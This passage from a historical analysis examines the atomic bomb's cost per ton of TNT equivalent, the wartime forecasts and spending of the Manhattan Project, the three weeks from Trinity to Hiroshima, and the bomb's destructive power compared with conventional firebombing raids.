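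The ratio of 140 therefore probably understates how much more destructive the bomb was than high explosives. But bombers could also burn cities with incendiaries, whose effect has little to do with their TNT equivalent, so the ratio is a poor guide to how the bomb compared with a fire raid.

### Cost per ton of TNT equivalent

The wartime program cost about $2 billion, and the two bombs dropped on Japan had a combined yield of 36 kilotons, which works out to about $56,000 per ton of TNT equivalent. This figure is high because it assigns the whole cost of the laboratories and factories to two bombs. The United States had built nine bombs by the end of the Bikini tests in 1946, according to the figures that AI Impacts uses. If each yielded 20 kilotons, the same $2 billion comes to about $11,000 per ton, excluding the cost of running the factories after the war.

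The cost of making one more bomb better reflects what a military planner would have paid once the factories existed. AI Impacts bases its estimate of that cost on an anecdote. Just before the Nagasaki mission took off, Admiral William Purnell asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what the bomb cost. Sweeney said about $25 million, and Purnell replied, "See that we get our money's worth." The bomb's yield was 21 kilotons, so $25 million works out to about $1,200 per ton.

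AI Impacts found a TNT price of 44 cents a pound in a 1918 congressional hearing. That is $970 per metric ton, or about $1,150 at 1945 prices.

| What is counted | Cost per metric ton of TNT equivalent, in 1945 dollars |
|---|---|
| Wartime program, divided by the two bombs dropped on Japan | $56,000 |
| Wartime program, divided by the nine bombs built by 1946 | $11,000 |
| One more bomb at $25 million | $1,200 |
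| TNT at the 1918 price, adjusted for inflation | $1,150 |

On these figures, one more bomb cost about as much as the same energy in TNT. AI Impacts reports a larger gap, $16,800 for nuclear explosives against about $10,500 for TNT in 2014 dollars, mostly because it adjusted the TNT price as if it dated from 1920 rather than 1918, and inflation was steep between those years. Neither comparison suggests a jump in explosive energy per dollar.

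AI Impacts acknowledges that the evidence is thin. The bomb's cost comes from a remark made on an airfield, and the price of TNT comes from the previous war. If mass production had brought TNT down to 10 cents a pound by 1945, the bomb would have cost about five times as much as TNT for the same energy. The TNT price also leaves out the bomb case, which the $25 million presumably includes. AI Impacts found no long series of prices for explosives, so it could not have measured the size of a discontinuity in years even with an exact cost for the bomb.

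J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, took a much more favorable view when he testified to a Senate committee in December 1945. Ptak (2019), a bookseller who writes about the history of science, reprints the exchange. Oppenheimer had seen the cost of getting explosive to the enemy put at $10 a pound. At that rate, delivering 10,000 tons of conventional explosive would cost $200 million. He said atomic bombs would be more than 100 times cheaper for the same tonnage, and between 10 and 100 times cheaper for the same area destroyed.

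Including delivery is reasonable, since it made up most of the cost of conventional bombing. At $10 a pound, delivering a metric ton of explosive cost $22,000, about 20 times the price of the TNT. An atomic bomb and its delivery would have to cost less than $2 million to be more than 100 times cheaper than $200 million, but the Nagasaki bomb had reportedly cost $25 million. Oppenheimer was probably thinking of later production. He did not give the bomb's cost, which was secret, and said the exact advantage would depend on policy.

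The price of the bomb matters even more when the comparison is by area. By the 2/3 rule, the Nagasaki bomb covered about as much area as 760 separate one-ton bursts. If the bomb cost $25 million, covering the area of one burst cost $33,000, more than the $22,000 it cost to deliver a ton of conventional explosive. If the bomb cost $2 million, the figure falls to $2,600.

Other estimates were also optimistic. Ptak (2008) describes a paper from late 1945 in which the physicist William Shockley estimated that destroying a square mile would cost one-hundredth as much with atomic bombs as by conventional means. According to Time's *World War III Preview*, General Henry Arnold, who had commanded the US Army Air Forces, believed that $200 million worth of atomic bombs could have done everything the B-29 bombers did to Japan. At $25 million each, that would have bought only eight bombs, far too few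 for the dozens of cities the B-29s had burned, so he must have expected the bombs to become much cheaper.

In 1947 the War Department still listed the bomb's "relative high cost as a single weapon" among its limitations. Costs later fell a great deal. AI Impacts calculated a cost of about $400 per ton of TNT equivalent from a 2013 American plan for some 3,000 weapons at $60 billion, roughly one-fortieth of its per-ton estimate for one additional bomb in the 1940s. Some of the weapons in the plan may have been refurbished older ones, in which case the comparison overstates the fall in cost.

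## Forecasts and spending before any test

The United States spent most of the bomb program's $1.9 billion before anyone had set off a nuclear explosion. A cheap trial was impossible because a small piece of fissile material does not explode, and making a large piece required building factories first. The government had to rely on physicists' calculations, which underestimated the yield and greatly underestimated the cost. But the predicted bomb was so much more powerful than any chemical explosive that even a tenth of the forecast power would have been a great advance.

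### Two British forecasts

In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated that a chain reaction would need 44 tons of uranium, far more than an airplane could carry. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in England, instead considered nearly pure uranium-235. In 1940 they told the British government in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* that more than about one pound of it would explode, and that a bomb would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite.

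They were less precise about production, expecting that separating the uranium-235 would take at least several months. They had too little experience of large chemical plants to estimate the cost, but wrote that it was "certainly not prohibitive". They estimated that producing 100 grams a day would require about 100,000 separating tubes.

The critical mass is about 30 times larger than they thought. Nobody had yet measured how uranium-235 behaves when fast neutrons hit it, so they assumed a value for the chance of fission. According to a 1994 note on the memorandum, that value was about three times too high, and the critical mass depends on its cube. The mistake probably helped their case, since they acknowledged that a larger critical size would make the bomb harder to build.

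The memorandum led the government to set up a committee, code-named MAUD, under the physicist George Thomson. According to the American Nuclear Society article *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls could not be members because they were refugees, so Thomson made them consultants. The committee had started "with more skepticism than belief", but in its July 1941 report on the *Use of Uranium for a Bomb*, it concluded that a uranium bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war.

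In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the committee's forecasts with what happened in the United States. The table uses his figures for American costs.

| | MAUD forecast, July 1941 | American outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in one bomb | 25 pounds | Five or six times as much |
| Energy released | 3,600 tons of TNT | 15,000 tons of TNT |
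| Cost of building the plant | $20 million | At least $870 million |
| Rate of production | Three bombs a month | One bomb every two months |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | $97 million |
| Uranium ready for the first bomb | End of 1943 | Summer of 1945 |

The 3,600 tons is Ord's figure for the energy. The committee described the bomb as equal in destructive effect to 1,800 tons of TNT.

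The worst forecast was the cost of the plant. The committee wanted a kilogram of uranium-235 a day. By the end of the war the American plants were producing roughly that much, but they had cost more than 40 times the forecast to build.

The committee also expected the bomb to be considerably cheaper than ordinary explosives for the energy it released. Ord puts the cost of the Hiroshima bomb at $97 million, excluding the cost of building the plants. That is about $6,500 per ton of TNT equivalent, more than five times the price of TNT. The estimate divides the plants' early running costs among only three bombs, so later ones would have been cheaper.

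The committee's forecast of the time required was much better than it looks. It allowed about 30 months and warned that any delay in starting would delay the bomb by the same amount. The United States did not commit itself to full-scale plants until December 1942, and the uranium for the first bomb was ready about 31 months later. But the United States kept to this schedule only by spending far more than the committee had imagined.

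The committee came closest on energy per kilogram. It thought the bomb's firing mechanism, which made up most of the weight, would weigh no more than a ton. That implies about 3,600 times the energy of the same weight of TNT, and the actual figure for the Hiroshima bomb was about 3,400. The close match was partly luck, because the real bomb was about four times as heavy as forecast and released about four times as much energy. Even so, the report gave its readers a good idea of the size of the performance jump four years before it happened.

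### Doubts and the decision to build

Rutherford's "moonshine" remark of 1933, as quoted in *The Nuclear Age Begins*, applied to "the means at present at our disposal" and to the knowledge of the time, a qualification that people often leave out. He was right on those terms, since fission was not discovered until five years later. Ord adds that Rutherford repeated the dismissal until his death in 1937, but also privately warned a minister in the War Office that nuclear energy might one day have a decisive effect on war. He may have been trying to discourage people from looking for it.

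Fermi was skeptical even after the discovery of fission. By Szilard's account, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, put it at about 10 percent. Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant assuming that it would happen and taking precautions. A 10 percent chance was a good reason for a government to pay for more research, even if it was also a good reason for a physicist not to announce a result.

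In 1939 Niels Bohr objected that nobody could make a bomb without turning the United States into one huge factory. He had identified the main obstacle, the scale of industry required, but exaggerated it. The bomb program took about 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944, its most expensive year.

For much of 1941, American scientists were thinking about uses for uranium other than bombs. That spring, the physicist Arthur Compton reviewed its military applications in *Report of the Uranium Committee*. He listed first radioactive material that airplanes could scatter over enemy territory, and then power for submarines and other ships.

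The British work changed this. According to Gosling, a draft of the MAUD report reached Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American war research, in July 1941, just after they received a disappointing American review. But Lyman Briggs, who ran the government's uranium committee, had filed his copy without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied, and persuaded Ernest Lawrence, an influential physicist in California, to press for a larger effort. On 6 November, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported to the academy's president that fission explosives might become the predominant factor in war within a few years.

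By December 1942 the US government was ready to build full-scale plants. Chicago Pile-1 had just shown that a reactor could work, which made it more likely that large reactors could produce plutonium. But no one yet had direct evidence that a bomb would explode. According to Ord, the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before it made a major commitment, and more than 100 times as much in the three years after.

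Ord compares the decision to an auction in which every bidder pays, even the losers. A government that spent too little would lose its money and get no weapon, and nobody knew how much was enough. Germany could have afforded a similar program, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States did on the bomb, but its physicists never made the case for one. The Americans feared that they would, and Frisch and Peierls had argued that the only effective answer to a German bomb was the threat of another. The MAUD Committee thought the work would be worthwhile even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, because no country would want to be without such a weapon.

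### Where the money went

The bomb program, now usually called the Manhattan Project, had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which draws on Stephen Schwartz's book *Atomic Audit*, gives this breakdown:

| Site or activity | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | $1,188 million | 63% |
| – Gaseous diffusion plant | $512 million | 27% |
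| – Electromagnetic plant | $478 million | 25% |
| – Headquarters and utilities | $156 million | 8% |
| – Laboratories and test reactor | $27 million | 1% |
| – Thermal diffusion plant | $16 million | 1% |
| Hanford, Washington | $390 million | 21% |
| Uranium, graphite and other special materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
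| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |

The three Oak Ridge plants named after their separation methods enriched uranium, meaning they raised its share of uranium-235. Hanford made plutonium. The table excludes Army Air Forces spending on aircraft and crews.

Wellerstein (2013) points out in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 percent of the money went to the plants that produced fissile material and only 4 percent to Los Alamos, the site that dominates most popular accounts. Nearly three-quarters of the total was for building and equipping facilities rather than running them. The United States was paying for a system that could keep making bombs, and the first few were expensive because that system had to be built first.

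This was a large sum for one weapon but a small part of total American war spending, which Ord puts at $296 billion, about 160 times as much. The army spent three times as much on tanks as the government spent on the bomb.

Employment on the program peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000, or almost one in every thousand Americans. Many workers soon left because conditions were bad, so about half a million people worked on it at some point. Roughly two-thirds of the labor was construction. In April 1945 Oak Ridge still had about 79,000 workers, while Los Alamos had about 6,100.

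Fissile material also largely determined when the bombs would be ready. On 23 April 1945 General Leslie Groves, who directed the program, sent the secretary of war a detailed schedule in *Atomic Fission Bombs* (Groves, 1945). He expected the first uranium bomb around 1 August, the second before the end of the year and then one about every sixty days. He also expected to have enough plutonium for a test in early July. *Los Alamos*, the laboratory's own history, records that enough had arrived by the end of June, and the Trinity test followed about two and a half weeks later.

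### Several routes at once

In December 1942 nobody knew which production method would work, so the program's leaders decided to build three major plants, two to enrich uranium by different methods and one to make plutonium in reactors. Groves recalled that they had expected difficulties to force them to abandon at least one method. All three worked, but none was so much better that he felt safe giving up the others.

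The uranium methods turned out to be more useful in combination, because each worked best at a different level of enrichment. The program used the output of one plant as the starting material for the next, and late in the war it added a small thermal diffusion plant for the first stage. That plant could not have produced weapons-grade uranium alone, but it cost only $16 million and made the electromagnetic plant more productive.

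The program also spent $27 million on heavy water plants in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors, a backup it never needed. It could afford such precautions because, as Ord notes, it was shorter of time than of money. The government acquired the Hanford site in early 1943, and the first reactor there did not reach full power until February 1945. If the program had waited for one method to fail before building a plant for another, it could have lost about two years.

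One of these failures nearly happened in 1944, when Los Alamos found that it could not use plutonium in a gun-type bomb. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) describes how Oppenheimer responded on 20 July by giving implosion "all possible priority", while telling his staff not to neglect anything essential to the uranium bomb. He reorganized the laboratory within weeks. Groves had to give up his hope of having an implosion bomb in late spring 1945, but by then his plans for attacking Japan relied on the uranium bomb.

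With hindsight, the United States could have saved a lot of money by making only plutonium. Uranium enrichment, including the utilities at Oak Ridge, cost about $1.16 billion, three times as much as plutonium production at Hanford, and the uranium bomb was ready only a few days before the first plutonium bomb for combat. But in the summer of 1944 the laboratory had a reliable design only for uranium, so giving up enrichment then would have made the whole program depend on implosion.

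The policy did not cover every option, because the program gave up on centrifuges after early mechanical trouble. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union built working centrifuges, which proved about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime engineers could have succeeded too if they had reconsidered their basic design instead of making small changes to it.

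### Guesses before Trinity

By April 1945 the program could predict well when the bombs would be ready, but it was much less sure of their yields. Groves expected the uranium bomb to yield the equivalent of 8,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15,000. He expected only 4,000 to 6,000 tons from the implosion bomb, about a quarter of what the Trinity test produced.

Los Alamos remained just as cautious until the last week. It took safety precautions for a yield of up to 20,000 tons, but designed its measurements for 100 to 10,000 tons, and on 10 July it still considered 4,000 the most likely result. Scientists also ran a betting pool. These guesses come from *Los Alamos*, Carr, Science Musings (1992), Nuclear Museum's *Enormous Uncertainties* and Conant (1945), in *Notes on the "Trinity" Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range*:

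| Scientist | Guess, in tons of TNT | Compared with 21,000 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Norman Ramsey | 0 | – |
| J. Robert Oppenheimer | 200 or 300, depending on the account | About 1% |
| George Kistiakowsky | 1,000 | 5% |
| James Conant, who did not enter the pool | 4,400 | 21% |
| Hans Bethe | 8,000 | 38% |
| Isidor Rabi | 18,000 | 86% |
| Edward Teller | 45,000 | 214% |

Rabi won, but he had chosen 18,000 only because others had taken all the low numbers, so his success is poor evidence that anyone could predict the yield. The low guesses partly reflected doubts about implosion. Kistiakowsky, who was in charge of the explosives, was confident that his part would work but did not trust the physicists' calculations of the yield.

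Two days before Trinity, Los Alamos tested a full-size implosion assembly without plutonium, and the first results suggested that the real device would fail. Kistiakowsky bet Oppenheimer a month's salary against $10 that it would work. Bethe then rechecked the data and concluded that Trinity would probably succeed.

The laboratory had ordered a 214-ton steel container so that it could recover the plutonium if the conventional explosives went off without a nuclear explosion. It abandoned this plan in March, by which time it was more confident and expected more plutonium. During the Trinity test, the unused container stood 800 yards from the bomb.

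A forecast of 4,000 tons was wrong by a factor of five, but even at that yield the bomb would have released more than 800 times the energy of its own weight in TNT. The possibility of complete failure was more serious, and only a full-scale test could rule it out.

The scientists also had to settle without a test whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, as Teller suggested in 1942. Bethe, and later the physicist Emil Konopinski, calculated that it could not. At Trinity, the flash lasted so long that Conant first thought the atmosphere had caught fire. Ord objects that secrecy prevented outside scientists from checking the calculations. He points to Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954, which released three times as much energy as Los Alamos had predicted because scientists there had misjudged one of the fuel's ingredients.

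### Secrecy and surprise

Szilard tried to keep nuclear research secret before any government asked him to. In March 1939 he and Teller argued against publishing evidence that a chain reaction might be possible. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision. The French group published its results anyway, and on 29 April *The New York Times* ran an article on the possibility of huge fission explosions. German officials held a secret meeting on fission the same day.

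Szilard had more success in 1940. He persuaded Fermi to withhold his finding that graphite worked well in a reactor, and the physicist Louis Turner to withhold a paper on the material later named plutonium. Ord thinks withholding the graphite result probably helped keep Germany dependent on heavy water, though he notes that Soviet physicists published a good measurement for graphite that year, which the Germans seem not to have noticed.

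The government later imposed much stricter controls. Groves reported that seven members of Congress knew the program's general purpose. A voluntary press code banned words such as "atomic" and "fission", and officials who read Groves's most secret reports had to hand them back. Most people who worked on the program did not know its purpose. Harry Truman got his first full briefing on it nearly two weeks after he became president.

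The bomb stayed secret even after the Trinity test. The army had prepared a story about an exploding ammunition dump, and newspapers across the region printed a version of it on 17 July. People as far away as Gallup, more than 200 miles from the site, had noticed the explosion. Some thought a bomber had blown up, and others suspected a meteor or an earthquake.

On 6 August Truman announced the bomb's power, the $2 billion cost and the peak workforce of 125,000 in a single statement. The public had heard almost nothing about nuclear weapons since the speculation of 1939 and 1940, so the advance seemed to happen in a day. People inside the program had been reading forecasts of yields of thousands of tons of TNT since 1941. For them, the main surprises at Trinity were that implosion worked the first time and that the yield was several times higher than most had expected.

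Soviet intelligence had also followed the program for years. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official spying for Moscow, sent a summary of the MAUD report, perhaps before most American scientists in the field had seen its results. By March 1943 Soviet physicists had learned from spies that a reactor could run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb, and by March 1945 they knew about implosion. Groves told the secretary of war that army intelligence and the FBI were carefully watching Soviet attempts to get information, but neither stopped Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, from passing on detailed plans. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet program one or two years.

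Despite this knowledge, the Soviet Union spent far less than the United States during the war. In 1943 its program had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The spies' reports were sometimes unreliable and could not prove that a bomb would work. The government expanded the program immediately after Hiroshima.

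## The three weeks from Trinity to Hiroshima

The United States spent most of the three weeks between the Trinity test and the bombing of Hiroshima shipping the bomb, assembling it and waiting for clear skies. The test did not determine the date of the bombing. The Hiroshima bomb had a different design, part of it sailed for the Pacific on the day of the test, and the crews who would drop it had been training for months.

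### From the test to the surrender

The Trinity test took place at 5:30 a.m. on 16 July 1945, the day before the American, British and Soviet leaders opened their conference at Potsdam, near Berlin. Carr explains that President Truman needed to know whether he had a working bomb before he negotiated with Joseph Stalin. In May Truman had told a former ambassador that he wanted to delay the talks until July, after the test (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents).

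Also on 16 July, the cruiser *Indianapolis* left San Francisco for Tinian, an island about 1,500 miles south of Japan, carrying the gun and some of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Three transport planes carried the other components, as Gosling notes. All the parts had arrived by 29 July and the bomb was ready at the end of the month, according to Wellerstein's *Did the U.S. plan to drop more than two atomic bombs* (2020).

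On 24 July Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, showed Truman a telegram listing when atomic bombs were expected to be ready. One bomb of the type tested at Trinity was due about 6 August and another about 24 August, with more to follow at an increasing rate. Truman was delighted and said the telegram gave him his cue for a warning to Japan. It left out the uranium bomb, and Wellerstein writes in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that it is unclear whether Truman understood that two bombs would fall in quick succession.

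Groves drafted the order to use the bombs, and General Thomas Handy, the acting chief of staff, signed it on 25 July. *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* (Handy, 1945) directed the air force to attack Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after about 3 August as the crew could see the target. As more bombs became ready, the air force was to drop them on these cities.

A day later the American, British and Chinese governments issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" but did not mention the bomb. Japan's prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, apparently told journalists that his government could only ignore the declaration.

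Bad weather then delayed the attack until 6 August, when the crew of the *Enola Gay* bombed Hiroshima at 8:15 a.m. Officers on Tinian moved the second attack from 10 August to 9 August because of a poor forecast for the 10th, without consulting anyone in Washington. On 9 August clouds or smoke hid Kokura, the main target, so the crew on that mission bombed Nagasaki instead.

The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August. Two days later Japan offered to surrender if the emperor kept his powers. The United States did not accept this condition, and on 14 August Japan agreed to the Allied terms. Emperor Hirohito announced the surrender by radio on 15 August, 30 days after Trinity. Historians still disagree about how much the bombs contributed to Japan's decision to surrender.

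### Preparations before the test

The Army Air Forces formed the 509th Composite Group, the unit that would drop the bombs, in December 1944, seven months before the first nuclear explosion. It flew modified B-29 bombers and practiced with "pumpkins", conventional bombs shaped like the plutonium bomb. By late April 1945 its first members were about to leave for the Pacific.

The atomic missions could use an existing air base on Tinian. American forces had captured the island in the summer of 1944 and made it the largest air base of the war, and B-29s based there were already burning Japanese cities. The high command chose Tinian for the 509th in late February 1945, and work on facilities for assembling the bombs began in May. *Victory*, a history of the bombs' delivery, dates the team responsible for this work to March. The team was assigned to get a bomb into combat as soon as possible after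 a test.

The choice of targets was also well advanced. A committee of officers and scientists met in late April to consider 17 places in Japan, and by mid-May it had cut the list to five. By the end of June the military had closed four cities to ordinary bombing to keep them intact for the atomic bomb. Stimson then removed Kyoto, and Nagasaki replaced it in late July.

With all this in place, the 21 days from Trinity to Hiroshima divide roughly as follows:

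- 13 days until the last parts of the bomb reached Tinian
- 2 days to finish it
- 3 days until the earliest date in the order
- 3 days of waiting for the weather

The crew had to wait for good weather because the bomb was to be aimed by eye. Aiming by radar could put a bomb several miles off target, so that a bomb of this size might only graze a city. In *Plan of Operations*, written on 24 July, General Groves (1945) expected the uranium bomb to be ready between 1 and 10 August and warned that the crew might then have to wait several more days, so the bombing of Hiroshima could easily have come a week later.

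The interval would have been much longer without the early start. The 509th needed almost eight months to get from its founding to its first atomic attack. If the air force had formed the group only after a successful test, and it had needed the same time, the attack would have come in about March 1946.

### The untested uranium bomb

Groves had planned since at least the spring to use the uranium bomb without a full test. In his April 1945 *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, he based the whole plan of operations on this bomb, which he expected to be ready around 1 August. Implosion bombs would be used as well when they became available. The schedule for Hiroshima therefore did not depend on Trinity. The uranium bomb was ready within a day or so of Groves's April estimate.

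Los Alamos tested every component of the uranium bomb and ran experiments to check that the uranium would behave as expected. The bomb could still have failed, because it had to survive a long flight and go off at the right moment. Carr, quoted in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs*, therefore overstates the case in calling the bomb's success "a mathematical certainty". Wellerstein (2012) notes in *The Third Shot and Beyond (1945)* that the laboratory had calculated a fairly high chance of a bomb failing, and that three successes out of three are a very small sample.

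Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the Trinity test, later gave two reasons for testing the plutonium bomb before using it. The step from laboratory experiments to a working implosion device was enormous, and a failure over Japan would have lost the advantage of surprise and might have given the enemy the plutonium. The second reason applied equally to the uranium bomb, but the laboratory accepted that risk because it trusted the gun design and had no uranium to spare for a test.

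Scarce uranium also limited what the gun-type bomb could do in the war. On Groves's April schedule, the second bomb would be ready only by the end of the year. The physicist Norman Ramsey warned in a laboratory memorandum that with so few bombs, "their military effectiveness will probably be relatively small". Implosion needed less material, and Groves hoped it would provide a bomb every ten days from late August.

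Trinity therefore mattered much more for the attacks after Hiroshima than for Hiroshima itself. If implosion had failed and nobody had found a quick remedy, the United States could have used one atomic bomb in August and perhaps no other until near the end of the year. The military plan did not require Truman and Stimson to wait for the test result, but they approved the order only after hearing that Trinity had worked, so a failure might also have made them hesitate over the first attack.

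Trinity's success gave Oppenheimer a reason to abandon the gun-type bomb, and he suggested to Groves that Los Alamos could use its uranium to make several implosion bombs instead. According to Wellerstein, Groves refused because the change would cause a delay, even though it would have greatly increased the number of bombs. The United States then bombed Hiroshima with the gun-type design, which Oppenheimer already considered a poor use of uranium.

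The plutonium implosion bomb was first used in combat at Nagasaki, 24 days after its first test. The parts for the Nagasaki bomb reached Tinian by 2 August, and the team there finished it on 7 August. Groves's plan required at least three days between attacks, so 9 August was the earliest possible date after Hiroshima. The bomb was ready so soon after the test because the Hanford reactors had continued to make plutonium in the meantime. In April, Groves had expected the first implosion bomb for combat to be ready only in late August.

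### Three possible starting points

Someone who thinks that Trinity is too late a starting point can count from an earlier event:

| First demonstration | What it showed | Time to Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission, December 1938 | A neutron can split a uranium nucleus | 6 years 7 months (about 2,420 days) |
| Chicago Pile-1, 2 December 1942 | A chain reaction can sustain itself | 2 years 8 months (978 days) |
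| Trinity, 16 July 1945 | A chain reaction can produce a large explosion | 21 days |

The discovery of fission is the best starting point for judging how much warning the science gave. Physicists in several countries saw within weeks that a chain reaction might follow. A government that took them seriously in early 1939 had more than six years before the first attack, which is fast for a new industry based on new physics but hardly sudden. The objection to this date is that Hahn and Strassmann had detected traces of barium but had not built a device, and most technologies would look slow if historians counted from the discovery of the effect behind them.

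Chicago Pile-1 was a working device, and measuring from it makes comparison with civilian power easier because bombs and power stations both need a chain reaction. But the Hiroshima bomb did not depend on it. The bomb's uranium came from the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, which could have produced it without any reactor. The plutonium bomb did need reactors, so the count from Chicago should end at Nagasaki, three days after Hiroshima. On either count, the United States went from a half-watt reactor to a usable weapon in under three years, mainly because it built the factories while it was still doing the research.

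Trinity can be counted as the first demonstration because it was the first time anyone produced the effect the military wanted. A bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, so its builders had not worked up to Trinity through a series of tiny nuclear explosions that might be counted instead. Anyone who needed proof before believing in the bomb had three weeks to react before Hiroshima, and only if they knew about the test.

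However, Trinity came unusually late in the development of the weapon. By then the United States had the factories, the aircraft, the crews and a list of targets, and was about to ship another bomb. Any technology would seem to arrive suddenly if it were first demonstrated when its user had everything else ready. The three-week gap reflects how thoroughly the Americans had prepared, so it is poor evidence of how quickly a newly demonstrated weapon normally becomes useful.

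### The third bomb

Nobody in charge expected two bombs to end the war. Just after Trinity, Groves told Oppenheimer they would probably have to drop a third and perhaps a fourth. The order of 25 July also covered these attacks, so the bombing would continue unless somebody stopped it.

The third bomb was originally due on 24 August. On 10 August Groves (1945) reported to General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, that Los Alamos had gained four days in manufacture. It would ship the last components on 12 or 13 August, and the bomb would be ready to drop in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August.

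Truman halted the atomic attacks that same day. Marshall wrote on Groves's memorandum that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan without the president's express authority. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace wrote in his diary that Truman told the cabinet the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. The plutonium for the third bomb stayed in New Mexico.

Planning still continued, and on 13 August Colonel L. E. Seeman, an assistant to Groves, discussed the next bombs by telephone with General John Hull, a senior war planner. Airminded's *The third atomic bomb* (2009), a blog post on the conversation, gives Seeman's date for the third bomb as 19 August, whereas Wellerstein gives 23 August. The earlier date fits better with Groves's memorandum, which allowed about five days from shipment to readiness. A bomb that left New Mexico on 14 August would have been ready on the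 19th, ten days after Nagasaki.

Seeman told Hull to expect about three bombs a month, with possibly seven available by the end of October. Hull wondered whether to drop each one as it arrived or save them up to support an invasion. Groves had sent Marshall a longer forecast two weeks earlier. These are the figures from Groves (1945), in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, with the three bombs he expected in August:

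| Month in 1945 | Bombs expected |
|---|---|
| August | 3, including the two dropped on Japan |
| September | 3 or 4 |
| October | 3 or 4 |
| November | At least 5 |
| December | 7 |

That makes at least 21 bombs in five months, and Groves expected the rate to increase considerably in early 1946. He could have raised the rate slightly by mid-October with a new design that combined uranium and plutonium, but the change might have delayed production by ten days at first. He preferred to wait until he had seen what the existing bombs did to Japan.

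The forecast may have been optimistic. Groves warned that faster plutonium production could make some of the bombs weaker, and the war ended before it was clear whether the plants and Los Alamos could keep up the pace. Production then fell, and Wellerstein notes that it did not recover until about 1948. The United States had built only nine bombs by the summer of 1946. But even one bomb a month would have allowed the attacks to continue through the fall.

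On the afternoon of 14 August, Truman told the British ambassador that he now had "no alternative" but to order an atomic attack on Tokyo. News of Japan's surrender arrived soon afterward.

### If the bomb had come after the war

We can only guess how long the interval would have been in peacetime. A delay of three weeks might not have kept the uranium bomb out of the war, even though the bomb was ready only two weeks before Japan surrendered. Without the bombs, Japan might have fought on for longer, and American troops were due to land on the island of Kyushu on 1 November. A delay of two years, which the program might have suffered if it had tried one production method at a time, would almost certainly have kept the bomb out of the war.

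In that case there would probably have been no air group waiting on Tinian and no list of target cities. Groves would also have had little reason to reject Oppenheimer's suggestion, so Los Alamos might have abandoned the gun-type bomb and spent longer testing implosion. The first explosion would still have been an enormous jump in energy per kilogram, but the bomb might not have been used in war for years, if ever. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in peacetime, in August 1949, and never used one in war.

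The Soviet case is weak evidence, though, because by 1949 everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Leaders without that knowledge might have been more willing to use the bomb. The next major American war began in Korea in June 1950. If a president had used the bomb there for the first time, after a test in 1947, the interval would have been about three years instead of three weeks.

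## How much military value arrived at once

From its first use, the atomic bomb let one B-29 do damage that would otherwise have taken about 220 of them. If the bombs also made Japan surrender, which historians dispute, their effect on the war was equally sudden. But a lasting strategic advantage took years to build. Two years after Hiroshima, the United States had only 13 atomic bombs, and none was ready to drop.

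### Tokyo and Hiroshima

Until March 1945, American bombers over Japan mostly attacked aircraft factories from about 30,000 feet, and fewer than a tenth of their bombs hit the target area. General Curtis LeMay then sent the bombers in low, at night, with incendiaries instead of high explosives. On the night of 9 March they set fire to a crowded district of Tokyo in a strong wind. The fires left about a million people homeless, according to *Perdition*, an article on the firebombing of the city.

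The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which the government had set up to find out what air attacks achieved, compared this raid with the atomic attacks in *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (1946):

| Attack | Bombers | Bomb load | Square miles destroyed | Dead and missing | Injured | Deaths per square mile destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima | 1 | 1 atomic bomb | 4.7 | 70,000–80,000 | 70,000 | 15,000 |
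| Nagasaki | 1 | 1 atomic bomb | 1.8 | 35,000–40,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Tokyo, 9–10 March | 279 | 1,667 tons | 15.8 | 83,600 | 102,000 | 5,300 |
| Average of 93 raids on cities | 173 | 1,129 tons | 1.8 | 1,850 | 1,830 | 1,000 |

Destroying much of a city in one night was therefore not new. The 93 raids burned about 167 square miles between them, some 26 times the area that the two atomic bombs destroyed. But no single bomber had ever done it. Each bomber over Tokyo accounted for about 0.057 square miles, so the Hiroshima bomber destroyed

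4.7 / 0.057 ≈ 80

times as much. Compared with a bomber on an average raid, it destroyed about 450 times as much. The Nagasaki bomber destroyed about 30 times as much as one over Tokyo and 170 times as much as one on an average raid. These ratios leave out the weather and observation planes that went with each atomic bomber. If the Hiroshima mission counts as four aircraft, its advantage over the Tokyo raid falls to about 20 times.

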